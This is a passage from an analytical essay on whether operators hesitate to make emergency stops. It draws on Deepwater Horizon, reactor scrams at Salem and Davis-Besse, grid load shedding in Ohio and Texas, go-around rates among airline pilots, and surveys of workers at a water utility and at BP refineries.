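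The managers who hesitated at Piper were on other platforms, whereas the Deepwater Horizon had two people with a claim to command on board. BP had hired the vessel, a floating drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean, to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas rose from the well and exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people on board.

The Deepwater Horizon floated above the well in about 5,000 feet of water. Computer-controlled thrusters held it in place, and diesel engines generated the power. A wide pipe called the riser connected the rig to the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed.

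The crew had two kinds of emergency stop besides closing the well's ordinary valves. They could shut down the engines, which might otherwise draw in gas, race out of control and ignite it. They could also press a button to start the emergency disconnect system, in which blades in the blowout preventer would cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and the rig would then release the riser so it could move away. They could do this from the drill floor or the bridge.

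### Two minutes of gas alarms

According to BP's own investigation, published in September 2010, drilling mud overflowed onto the Deepwater Horizon's drill floor at about 21:40. Drilling mud is the heavy fluid that holds back pressure in a well. The drill crew diverted the flow and began trying to close the well. The first gas alarm sounded at 21:47. By 21:48 the engines were speeding up, and at 21:49 the rig lost power and the gas exploded.

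The officers on the bridge therefore had about two minutes from the first gas alarm to order an engine shutdown. The engineers could also have stopped the engines from their own control room, but they had less information. Andrea Fleytas, one of the bridge officers, testified that the engineers phoned to ask what was happening. She told them there was a problem controlling the well. She didn't tell them to shut down the engines, and they didn't do so on their own.

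In its 2011 investigation report, the US Coast Guard found that the bridge crew had no training or procedures on when to use the engine shutdown. It thought that using the shutdown as soon as the detectors found gas might have prevented or delayed the explosions near the engine rooms. The Coast Guard was right to be cautious, because other things on a drilling rig can ignite a large gas cloud.

There was a serious argument for leaving the engines on, because without them the rig would have lost its thrusters while still attached to the well and could have drifted far enough to damage the riser. The main fire pumps also needed electricity from the engines, so the crew would have had no water to fight a fire. Shutting down can create new dangers in many kinds of plant, and here an officer would have had two minutes to weigh them, with no procedure to follow.

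The explosion cut the power anyway, so the rig lost its thrusters and fire pumps without having removed a likely source of ignition. In hindsight, shutting down the engines at 21:47 looks like the better choice, but the failure to order a shutdown is poor evidence of reluctance. It looks more like uncertainty about what the alarms meant and who should act on them.

### Alarms set so that people could sleep

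The delay mattered because the gas detectors couldn't stop the engines by themselves. Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3*, which summarises an official investigation, says none of the rig's fire and gas detection systems shut anything down automatically. The people watching the alarms had no proper instructions on how to respond. Even the 2009 version of the international code for mobile drilling rigs gave little guidance on whether detectors should shut equipment down.

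According to Ships and Oil, the crew had also bypassed many alarms and detectors to avoid waking people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that the general alarm was "inhibited" because managers did not want false alarms to wake people in the middle of the night. The sensors still worked and their readings still reached the control panel, but someone on the bridge had to sound the alarm throughout the rig by hand.

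Transocean disputed that this was careless, saying the crew had set the alarm for manual use, in line with accepted maritime practice, so that a minor local problem would not wake the entire rig. That is reasonable if the person on the bridge sounds the alarm quickly when a problem is serious, but Fleytas did not sound it until after the explosions had begun.

Williams described another bypass that affected a shutdown directly. A system in the driller's cabin was supposed to keep gas out and, if that failed, cut power to the equipment there. Williams said he found it bypassed and put it back into service, but a supervisor bypassed it again and told him that it had been that way for five years and that the rest of the fleet did the same. Ships and Oil reports that a 2009 audit found the cabin's fire and gas panel showing so many alarm conditions that it would not have worked, and that the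 driller on duty had not known.

The inhibited general alarm delayed the warning to people elsewhere on the rig, but the bridge still received the gas alarms, so the inhibited alarm does not explain why nobody stopped the engines. The bypass in the driller's cabin removed an automatic shutdown close to where the gas came aboard. People had made both choices long before the emergency, when the usual drawback of leaving the systems on was a false alarm or an interruption to drilling, so neither choice was a delay by someone facing an emergency.

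Crews sometimes make such choices for safety, as well as for comfort or output. Piper's crew had switched the platform's fire pumps from automatic to manual to protect divers, who might otherwise be sucked towards the water intakes. Macleod and Richardson explain that diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. On the night of the fire, nobody could get through the smoke to start them.

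### Who could order the disconnect?

Jimmy Harrell, the Deepwater Horizon's offshore installation manager, was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The captain, Curt Kuchta, was in charge when it was travelling or in an emergency. Command was therefore supposed to pass from Harrell to Kuchta just when somebody might need to disconnect the rig from the well.

The Coast Guard found that command of the Deepwater Horizon did not pass immediately. Harrell was in the shower when the explosions happened and had to make his way to the bridge. Chris Pleasant, the supervisor responsible for the blowout preventer, got there before him and wanted to disconnect the rig from the well.

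Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Pleasant testified that he told Kuchta he was going to disconnect, and that Kuchta told him to calm down and not to do it. He said he pressed the button anyway. Steve Bertone, the chief engineer, remembered Pleasant saying he needed permission. According to Bertone, Kuchta agreed, but someone called out that they could not disconnect without the installation manager's approval. Harrell then arrived and approved it, and Pleasant pressed the button.

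Pleasant's account suggests that the captain was briefly reluctant and a subordinate overrode him, while Bertone's suggests that the captain was willing but people lost time over whose approval they needed. The Coast Guard's account is closer to Bertone's. It found that the captain asked the installation manager for permission, and that confusion over command may have affected the decision. This kind of rig was not supposed to have a dual command. The Coast Guard concluded that the Deepwater Horizon had one because the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, had put it in the wrong category through a clerical error.

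The confusion probably made no difference, because BP's findings suggest that pressing the disconnect button at 21:50 would have failed too. BP's timeline places the attempt to disconnect between 21:52 and 21:57, at most about eight minutes after the first explosion. The panel lights responded, but the riser did not release. BP concluded that the explosions and fire had very likely disabled the system before anyone tried it, probably by damaging the cables that carried the signal to the seabed.

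A disconnect before 21:49 would have had a better chance of working, because the cables were still intact. It might not have prevented the explosion, though. BP calculated that oil and gas had passed the blowout preventer and entered the riser by about 21:38, so some gas was already on its way up when the mud overflowed. Investigators who later examined the preventer also found that the drill pipe had bent off-centre, where the blades could not cut it cleanly. Still, an early disconnect that worked would have cut off the supply of fuel and allowed the rig to move away.

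The drill crew had the means to try disconnecting during those nine minutes, but they seem to have chosen the less drastic way to stop the flow first. One of them phoned a senior colleague to say that the well had blown out and that the toolpusher, who supervises the drilling, was closing it. The driller and the toolpusher both died, so nobody knows whether they considered disconnecting or, if they did, what held them back.

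## Do power station and grid operators hesitate too?

A scram is a reactor's emergency stop, in which control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The fuel still gives off heat afterwards, so the crew has to keep cooling it. A grid's emergency stop is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest, usually because power stations can't meet demand or lines are overloaded.

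NukeWorker's count shows that operators do scram reactors by hand, but it is harder to find out how often they held off. Control-room crews decide in minutes, often with a dozen alarms sounding, so confusion can explain a delay. Confusion is a much weaker explanation when companies and regulators take weeks to decide whether a reactor should shut down for an inspection, because they have time for meetings and calculations.

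### River grass at Salem

On 7 April 1994, the operators of Salem Unit 1, a reactor in New Jersey, spent about half an hour trying to keep it running as river grass clogged its water intake. The intake supplied the condenser, which turns steam from the turbine back into water. *Salem 1 Augmented Inspection Team (AIT) Findings* (Martin, 1994) gives the preliminary conclusions of the team that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to investigate.

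Between 10:16 and 10:43, five of the six pumps that drew in river water stopped. The operators reduced the reactor's power from 75%, at first by 1% a minute and later by as much as 8% a minute. The automatic rod control was out of service, so they had to move the rods by hand while adding boron to the coolant. They wanted to take the turbine off line, and the inspectors thought reducing power was an appropriate response.

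The crew lost control of the manoeuvre near the end. The shift supervisor sent the operator at the reactor controls to switch over electrical supplies before the power reduction had taken full effect. The reactor was soon producing less heat than the turbine was using, so the coolant became too cold. The supervisor pulled out some control rods himself, then told the operator to raise power without saying how far or how fast. The operator noticed that the coolant was below the minimum temperature for running the reactor, but did not make this clear to the supervisor. The operator raised power from 7% to 25% in about three minutes, and the reactor tripped automatically.

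Meanwhile, the senior shift supervisor, the most senior manager in the control room, had left the room to bypass a condenser interlock, hoping to restart one of the pumps. He did this without the required work controls, and his absence left the crew short-handed.

The low temperature and a false signal of high steam flow together set off the emergency injection of water. The coolant system filled completely, and its relief valves opened more than 300 times to keep the pressure down. The fuel was undamaged and there was no abnormal release of radiation.

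It is unclear whether the operators were reluctant to scram. They could see that the condenser was losing its cooling water, and nothing in the findings suggests that they lacked the authority to trip the reactor. They could have avoided the low-power manoeuvre that went wrong by scramming manually. But Martin does not mention production pressure. He emphasises that management had given no explicit guidance on when to trip the turbine or the reactor, so the crew tried to manage with normal procedures. One alarm procedure gave the wrong setpoint for tripping the turbine.

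The crew also had reason from experience to carry on. Grass had blocked the intake repeatedly that spring, and special work teams had usually got the pumps running again without a trip. Once before, operators had taken the turbine off line and kept the reactor at low power, with no further trouble. They may have been trying to do the same on 7 April, when the grass was much worse. If so, they misjudged the situation and may also have been reluctant to shut down, but the findings don't establish what they were thinking.

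The same crew behaved differently about 40 minutes later. By then they were working from emergency procedures, and when pressure in the coolant system fell rapidly, they decided to start the emergency injection by hand. The automatic system started it just before they did, but they went ahead anyway because they weren't sure the automatic logic was working. The inspectors praised their willingness to act. This is one crew on one day, but it suggests that clear instructions mattered more than the operators' boldness.

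Eleven years earlier, in February 1983, Salem's operators had shut the reactor down by hand when the automatic trip failed. According to the NRC, the protection system signalled a trip, but the circuit breakers that should have released the control rods did not open. The decision to shut down was easier that time because instrument readings had already crossed the limit, and the crew only had to do what the automatic system should have done.

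The company investigated the 1994 event and named operator error as the root cause but, according to Martin, did not examine why the errors had occurred. The NRC later cited the company for not promptly finding and correcting the cause of the false steam-flow signal, which had appeared after earlier trips in 1989, 1993 and February 1994.

### The industry's warning about slow scrams

Salem is a single event, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the safety body that US nuclear companies set up for themselves, provided broader though vaguer evidence. In September 1989 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the NRC that in a number of events since early 1988, operators had been slow to scram the reactor by hand when conditions warranted a rapid shutdown. Taylor (1989) passed the letter to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*.

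Pate worried that the NRC was making things worse by paying so much attention to the number of scrams. INPO had found that 37 of the 61 recent NRC plant assessments it reviewed mentioned automatic scrams. Where the rate looked high, the assessments typically stated or implied that the plant should reduce it. Pate feared that operators would come to see any scram as a mark against them and hesitate over one they needed. He compared this to an aviation regulator pressing pilots to take off.

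He admitted that nobody could directly attribute the slow scrams to pressure from the NRC, and he did not name any plants or say how many events there had been. INPO had an interest in the argument, because it wanted the industry to keep control of performance indicators. INPO was also encouraging companies to reduce unnecessary scrams, and each company had set targets for this. If the NRC's count of scrams can deter operators from shutting down a reactor, these targets presumably can too.

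The letter's best evidence that counting something can change behaviour comes from maintenance. At one station, the NRC's regional office had pressed for a smaller backlog of repair orders, and staff became reluctant to submit new ones. INPO's inspectors then found that an exceptionally large share of the faults they identified were missing from the repair system. The example shows that staff will act to keep a number down, but not that they would do so in an emergency, since it is easier to skip a repair order than to ignore a failing reactor.

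Taylor, who then ran the NRC's staff, did not accept that the agency was generally misusing its indicators, but he planned to issue clearer guidance. The dispute resumed a decade later, when the NRC began rating every reactor on a formal scram indicator.

### Did counting manual scrams discourage them?

The indicator measures how often a reactor scrams for each 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year's running:

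*Indicator = (unplanned scrams in the past four quarters ÷ hours the reactor was critical in those quarters) × 7,000*

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. A reactor that scrammed twice in the past year scores 2 if it ran for 7,000 hours and 4 if it ran for 3,500. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the first warning threshold at a level that 95% of reactors had met in the past.

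The NRC counts manual and automatic scrams equally, so an operator who expects an automatic scram within the next minute gains nothing by waiting for it. The incentive to wait arises when the operator thinks the plant might recover without a scram, as Salem's crew may have thought in 1994. Excluding manual scrams from the count would remove that incentive, but the NRC would then miss many of the events that had forced operators to act.

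In March 2000, weeks before the new system began, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of the count. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) includes the commissioners' replies. Richard Meserve, the chairman, understood that plant owners and others had discussed the point at length while designing the indicator and had not expected counting manual scrams to be a meaningful deterrent. The owners now seemed to disagree about whether it mattered in practice. Another commissioner, Nils Diaz, had warned for several years that counting manual scrams might restrict operators' safety actions. The commissioners kept manual scrams in the count for the time being and told their staff to look at the question again.

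The NRC staff tested a replacement indicator at 13 plants for six months from October 2000. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), the new indicator counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" and avoided the word "scram". It included any shutdown in response to abnormal conditions that took no more than 15 minutes, whatever method the operators used.

The NRC (2002) reported that the plants had recorded the same eight events under both indicators. But when staff reviewed the 92 scrams from 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple change of wording would have captured six, but nobody could find one that captured the other seven. The agency kept the old indicator, having also concluded that the replacement did not resolve the concern about deterring operators and would probably increase any risk of unintended effects.

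This was a reasonable decision about how to count scrams, but the trial could not have shown whether counting them discouraged operators from scramming. The NRC kept rating the 13 plants by the old indicator during the trial, so the operators' incentives never changed. Even if they had, eight scrams would have been far too few to reveal a difference. A proper test would have looked for times when a crew should have scrammed and didn't, which neither indicator records.

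Manual scrams still count towards the main scram indicator in 2026. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for NEI, Riti (2026) proposes dropping a separate indicator for scrams with complications, which are those accompanied by degraded plant conditions, arguing that it duplicates other checks and causes confusion. It had prompted four of the eight formal queries about indicators that plants had submitted since 2022. Riti assures the NRC that the main indicator already covers every unplanned scram, manual or automatic. NEI objected to this count in 2000 and now relies on it as a safeguard. That suggests the industry has come to accept the count, though it doesn't rule out that some operators have hesitated to scram a reactor because of it.

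### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

The decision on whether to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio took months. In 2001 inspectors at another plant found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle cracked most of the way round could break off and let the cooling water escape. Inspecting the nozzles required a shutdown, and in August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked plants at high risk to inspect them by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

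FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant was already due to shut down for refuelling. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the regulator handled this request.

The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect a leak. The manufacturer's six other reactors all had cracked nozzles, and three had the more dangerous cracks that run around the nozzle. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. In September the staff judged that continued operation into 2002 would meet only one of five safety principles, and they later doubted that one too. Their draft order to shut the plant down went to the commissioners on 21 November.

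The NRC then asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor 7°F cooler and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature over seven weeks would hardly slow the cracks. The staff thought the assigned operator would reduce the risk, but they later learned that this person would have other duties too. Within days the NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order.

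When Davis-Besse shut down in February, workers found the cracks. In March they found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a thin stainless steel lining that wasn't designed to hold the pressure still kept the coolant in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The plant stayed shut for two years.

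#### How the NRC estimated the risk

The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure that would cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and used FirstEnergy's estimate that about 1 in 370 such leaks would damage the core. It multiplied the two to get a yearly chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500. For seven weeks, the NRC arrived at about 1 in 200,000, although simply scaling the yearly figure gives closer to 1 in 140,000.

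GAO's consultants thought the real risk was higher, mainly because the calculation left out corrosion of the lid. The NRC knew that French plants had already found such corrosion. The agency had also not worked out how uncertain its estimate was. Even without corrosion, the estimated risk was higher than the NRC generally accepted.

#### Was money the reason?

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the shutdown was delayed "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. He pointed out that reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the agency's official goals. He also thought the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. GAO called this a Catch-22, because only a shutdown could provide the proof.

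In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) rejected almost all of this on behalf of the commissioners. He said the agency considered costs only after it was satisfied about safety, and that its experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern about letting the plant run until 16 February. The cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. The staff had not known about the corrosion, and he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them as if they had.

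Meserve is right that the cavity isn't evidence of what the staff knew in November 2001. The worst failure was that neither FirstEnergy nor the NRC had recognised corrosion that had been developing for years, and that wasn't reluctance to shut down. His defence of the decision to let the plant keep running is less convincing. The NRC had no guidance on when to close a plant, kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. GAO reports that some staff were worried about letting the plant run on, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector general's finding about money.

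The NRC's managers fit the strict definition of reluctance, since they saw a possible danger, had the power to order a shutdown and put it off. FirstEnergy's managers fit it too, as they could have closed their plant at any time. FirstEnergy's wish to combine the inspection with refuelling is fairly direct evidence of production pressure, because a separate shutdown would have reduced its output. GAO did not examine the company's conduct, which was under criminal investigation. In January 2006 the US Justice Department announced that FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary would pay $28 million. The subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing that the plant was safe to run past December. The NRC therefore based its decision partly on false information from a company with a financial reason to mislead it.

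### The load that nobody shed in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, while Davis-Besse was still shut, FirstEnergy's grid controllers had only minutes to decide whether to cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron. They did not cut them off, which allowed a local problem to become a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force published its final report in April 2004.

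The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed at 14:14 without the controllers noticing. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the main high-voltage lines into the area sagged into trees and tripped. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies and power stations called the controllers about odd readings, but for most of that time the controllers did not understand what was happening.

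By about 15:46 FirstEnergy, its neighbours and the regional coordinator, MISO, had begun to realise the system was in serious trouble. The task force concluded that by then only disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout, and that even this might have been too late. Nobody tried to do this, and another major line tripped just before 16:06. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

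FirstEnergy's controllers were best placed to cut the load because the customers were on their own system. FirstEnergy had no equipment in the area to shed load automatically when the voltage fell, so someone had to decide to do it. MISO was supposed to watch the wider region, but its own monitoring software was not working properly for most of the afternoon.

For the first hour and a half, the controllers did not act because they failed to recognise the danger. Reluctance could explain their inaction for at most the 20 minutes after 15:46, and even then they were still working out which lines they had lost. The task force did not find that they had considered shedding load and rejected it because of the cost or the blame.

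However, it thought blame could deter other controllers from shedding load. It recommended that lawmakers and regulators protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, and say publicly that shedding load is not a sign of failure. INPO had a similar worry about scrams.

### Ten thousand megawatts in Texas

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, quickly cut off customers on a much larger scale. A severe winter storm had frozen power stations and gas supplies while people were turning up their heating. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, reconstructed the night in a joint report that November.

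US grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, so controllers can judge the state of the whole grid from a single number. If the frequency falls too far for too long, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

| Time on 15 February | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:15 | ERCOT declares the first of three emergency levels |
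| 01:07 | It declares the second level |
| 01:20 | It declares the third level and orders utilities to shed 1,000 megawatts |
| 01:51 | Frequency falls below 59.4 hertz as more power stations fail |
| About 01:55 | Frequency reaches its lowest point, 59.302 hertz, and begins to recover |
| Within an hour of the first order | ERCOT has ordered cuts totalling 10,500 megawatts |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, more power stations could have disconnected automatically and brought down the whole grid, so ERCOT's controllers had used about half of their available time.

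ERCOT's controllers had several advantages over FirstEnergy's in Ohio. They could see the frequency falling and knew the limit. Their rules tied the emergency levels to measured reserves and frequency, so they did not have to argue about whether the situation was bad enough. ERCOT had authority over the whole grid, and each utility already knew its share of the cuts. The controllers had more than an hour of warning between the first emergency level and the first order. A limit agreed in advance probably made the decision easier, but working instruments may explain just as much of the difference, because FirstEnergy's controllers could not have acted on a limit they did not know they had crossed.

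ERCOT responded quickly once the frequency collapsed, but it had started cautiously. Its first order, at 01:20, was for less than a tenth of the power cuts the grid turned out to need that night, and the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz half an hour later. A larger first cut might have left a wider margin, but it would also have cut power to more homes during a freeze, based on a forecast that could have been wrong.

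The harm from stopping was severe as well. The cuts reached about 20,000 megawatts at their worst, and many customers had no power for days because utilities could not rotate the outages as planned. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which reduced generation further. The Texas health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from the cold. A total collapse would almost certainly have been worse, since restarting the grid from nothing could have taken weeks. But a scram usually puts a reactor in a safe state, whereas load shedding can itself endanger people, so a controller who pauses before ordering it may be thinking about lives rather than sales.

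Some grid failures happen too fast for anyone to hesitate. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large loss of generation, according to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The cause was excessive voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further. Automatic load shedding operated in the last seconds but could not prevent the collapse.

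## How common is the hesitation, and is it really reluctance?

Most of the evidence from refineries, platforms, reactors and grids comes from investigations, and agencies seldom investigate a plant that shut down in time. The record therefore contains mostly people who waited. It is good evidence that reluctance happens, but a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Why accident reports can't give a rate

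Suppose operators across an industry face 1,000 upsets that call for a shutdown. They shut down promptly in 900 and wait in 100. Luck or an automatic shutdown saves 95 of those 100 plants, and the other five explode. Investigators study the five explosions and find hesitation in every one, although operators hesitated in 10% of the upsets. The investigators would also find hesitation in every explosion if operators had waited in 500 of the upsets and five plants had still exploded.

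This is a selection effect, in which the way cases enter a record makes them unrepresentative. Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

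An accident investigator knows which of forty alarms warned of the explosion, but the operator saw all forty without knowing which mattered. Hindsight can therefore distort the case against an operator by making the danger seem more obvious than it was and a shutdown seem more clearly right.

To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to count every occasion on which stopping was warranted:

*Rate of reluctance = warranted stops that someone knowingly delayed ÷ all warranted stops*

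The rate of hesitation has to be calculated over all the times a stop was warranted, including prompt trips, late trips that did no harm, and times when nobody tripped the plant and nothing happened. A stop was warranted if the probability of danger, given the information available at the time, was above the trip threshold, whatever happened next. Counting the hesitations also requires evidence of what people knew.

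No process industry seems to publish a count of how often operators hesitate to shut down, and the NRC's figures cover only the emergency reactor shutdowns (scrams) that happened. A company could put many crews through the same upset on a simulator and time how long they take to shut down, but no real production would be at stake.

### Pilots who land when the rules tell them not to

Aviation comes closest to having the full count, because airliners record their speed, height and rate of descent throughout every flight, including those that end well. Airlines generally tell crews to make a go-around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again, if the approach is unstable. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, often 1,000 feet, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, descending too quickly or not yet set up to land.

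*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) examined how often crews obey the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. This report for the independent Flight Safety Foundation takes its main figures from earlier industry studies. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews land anyway in about 97% of those. In 10,000 approaches, up to 400 would be unstable, and crews would go around in about 12 of them.

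The true compliance rate may be even lower than 3%. Organisations that gave the Foundation their own figures off the record mostly reported between 3% and 5%, but their monitoring flagged an approach only when it broke more than one limit. Most airline policies require a go-around for a single breach, and crews are presumably even less likely to go around for one small deviation. However, a couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%, so human nature alone doesn't explain the low rate.

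The Foundation's researchers had earlier studied 76 landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997, and found the crew had begun a go-around in 17% of them. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, since many accidents follow a stable approach and a go-around can itself go wrong. Still, anyone with only the accident files would have thought crews went around much more readily than they do.

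#### Is this reluctance?

The 97% figure measures how often crews break a rule, not how often they knowingly delay a stop that the danger justified. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, noted from the project's early results that breaking the rule often has no bad consequences. Blajev and Curtis think the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

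Curtis's firm, the Presage Group, surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue. Some had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the previous five years. The firm assigned these pilots at random to describe one or the other.

| What the pilots reported | Those describing a go-around | Those describing an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The approach seemed risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
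| They expected the company to support a go-around (out of 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| The company criticised their decision (out of 6) | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| Company pressure to land influenced them (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Peer or professional pressure to land influenced them (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Their company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

The largest difference is in how dangerous the approach seemed. On average, the pilots who landed had not thought it very risky, and a pilot who sees no danger isn't reluctant in the strict sense. They had some grounds for confidence, because more of them were flying in clear weather and fewer faced wind shear or a wet or icy runway. Elsewhere in the survey, pilots said they could correct excess speed or a fast descent as late as about 500 feet, well below the height at which many policies require a go-around. In many of the 97%, pilots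 were probably applying their own limit instead of the company's.

The survey has weaknesses. The pilots described events that were about three years old on average, and those who landed safely may remember the approach as less alarming than it felt at the time. The random assignment may also have gone wrong, since 36% of the whole sample described a landing and only 16% a go-around, possibly because more people in one group gave up on the survey. And many of the pilots who landed regretted it. They gave an average of 4.15 out of 6 to the statement that they should not have made the decision they did, compared with 1.43 among those who went around. Some of the pilots who landed may well have had doubts at the time, which would count as reluctance.

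#### How a cockpit differs from a plant

Stopping ought to be easier for a pilot than for a plant operator. A go-around usually takes a few minutes and some fuel, whereas a reactor scram can halt output for days. Pilots also have numerical limits and clear authority, and their own lives are at stake.

On the other hand, pilots have more reason to continue than plant operators do. Landing ends the flight and most of the danger within a minute or two, whereas a plant that keeps running with a fault stays dangerous. Go-arounds also carry risks, and crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. The 3% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to refineries, but it shows that trained people with clear authority can routinely pass over a stop that their rules demand, even when they would lose little by stopping.

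### A water utility where crews stopped all the time

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), researchers at Griffith University in Australia, avoided the selection problem by watching ordinary working days. Their study, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, drew on three months that Havinga spent inside a water utility. He rode with six repair crews, ten operators in all, as they fixed leaks and burst pipes. He counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the planned time with its usual members, or decided not to.

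By that definition, crews stopped often. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half the jobs Havinga watched, and he saw at least one stopped job on more than half of his days in the field. The crews gave practical reasons, such as needing a bigger team or different equipment, running out of time in the shift, or having to cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Many of these decisions also made the work safer, but the operators were looking for the best way to get the job done and did not regard them as safety decisions.

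Crews seldom stopped work because of the formal rules. All but one of the crews said that some items on their safety checklists were impossible to follow, but they carried on because the next crew would have had the same problem. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist rule, when an operator realised that a job was inside a railway corridor and called for a rail observer. The operator already knew the rule and didn't open the checklist.

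The study builds on *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018), which reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Those workers described stopping as a harder decision. According to Havinga and colleagues, the workers mentioned fear of others' reactions, disagreements about the risk, and job security. Weber and colleagues concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as the individual's willingness.

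The difference between the two studies may come partly from their methods. People in a focus group tend to talk about memorable decisions rather than routine ones like handing a leaking pipe to another crew. In The Safety of Work's *How are stop work decisions made?*, a podcast episode about the water study, Havinga accepted that difficult stop decisions probably exist too. His host, David Provan, who worked on the focus groups, said his own team had never observed a decision being made.

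Neither study measures how often operators facing a danger are reluctant to stop. Most of the stops in Havinga's study wouldn't count toward that rate, because they didn't involve a danger, as when a crew postponed a noisy job until morning. The study does show when stopping is easy. A water crew could usually hand the job to someone better equipped, and nobody asked it to justify the decision. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, the crew carried on. Operators of a leaking crude unit are always in that position, since they can't hand it to another crew and switch to a different unit.

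### What BP's refinery workers expected to happen to them

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel interviewed workers and surveyed them about process safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The table gives the percentage of operators at each refinery who gave the worrying answer.

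| What operators indicated | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational pressures lead to cutting corners on process safety | 19% | 11% | 35% | 49% | 28% |
| After an incident, management does not put correcting hazards ahead of blame or discipline | 16% | 7% | 46% | 50% | 25% |
| They can't challenge their supervisor's decisions on process safety without fear | 12% | 9% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
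| They can't challenge refinery management's decisions on process safety without fear | 21% | 14% | 43% | 52% | 16% |

These questions are more relevant to shutdown decisions than Chevron's questions at Richmond about stopping unsafe work, because they concern process safety. But they are still about challenging somebody else's decision, and an operator might feel unable to argue with the refinery manager at a meeting but trip a furnace without hesitation, or the reverse.

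The most useful result is the difference between refineries. All five had the same owner, but operators at Toledo were about seven times as likely as those at Cherry Point to expect blame to come first. The panel thought that the better safety cultures at Cherry Point and Carson largely dated from before BP acquired them. So fear of blame seems to depend heavily on the site, and an industry-wide average would hide most of that variation.

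Contractors also found it harder to challenge refinery management than their own supervisors. Across the five refineries, 11% said they could not challenge their supervisor's decisions without fear, but 38% said this of refinery management. Managers often get involved in discussions about a shutdown, as they did at Richmond, so the 38% figure may be more relevant.

*The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of subscribers to a process safety mailing list, which asked whether the panel's findings at BP applied to other plants. Of the 331 respondents who had read at least part of the panel's report, 62.5% thought that about three-quarters or all of the findings did. This is informed opinion, but only 384 of the 5,106 people invited answered the survey, and those most impressed by the report may have been the most likely to reply.

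### Managers who set a limit in advance

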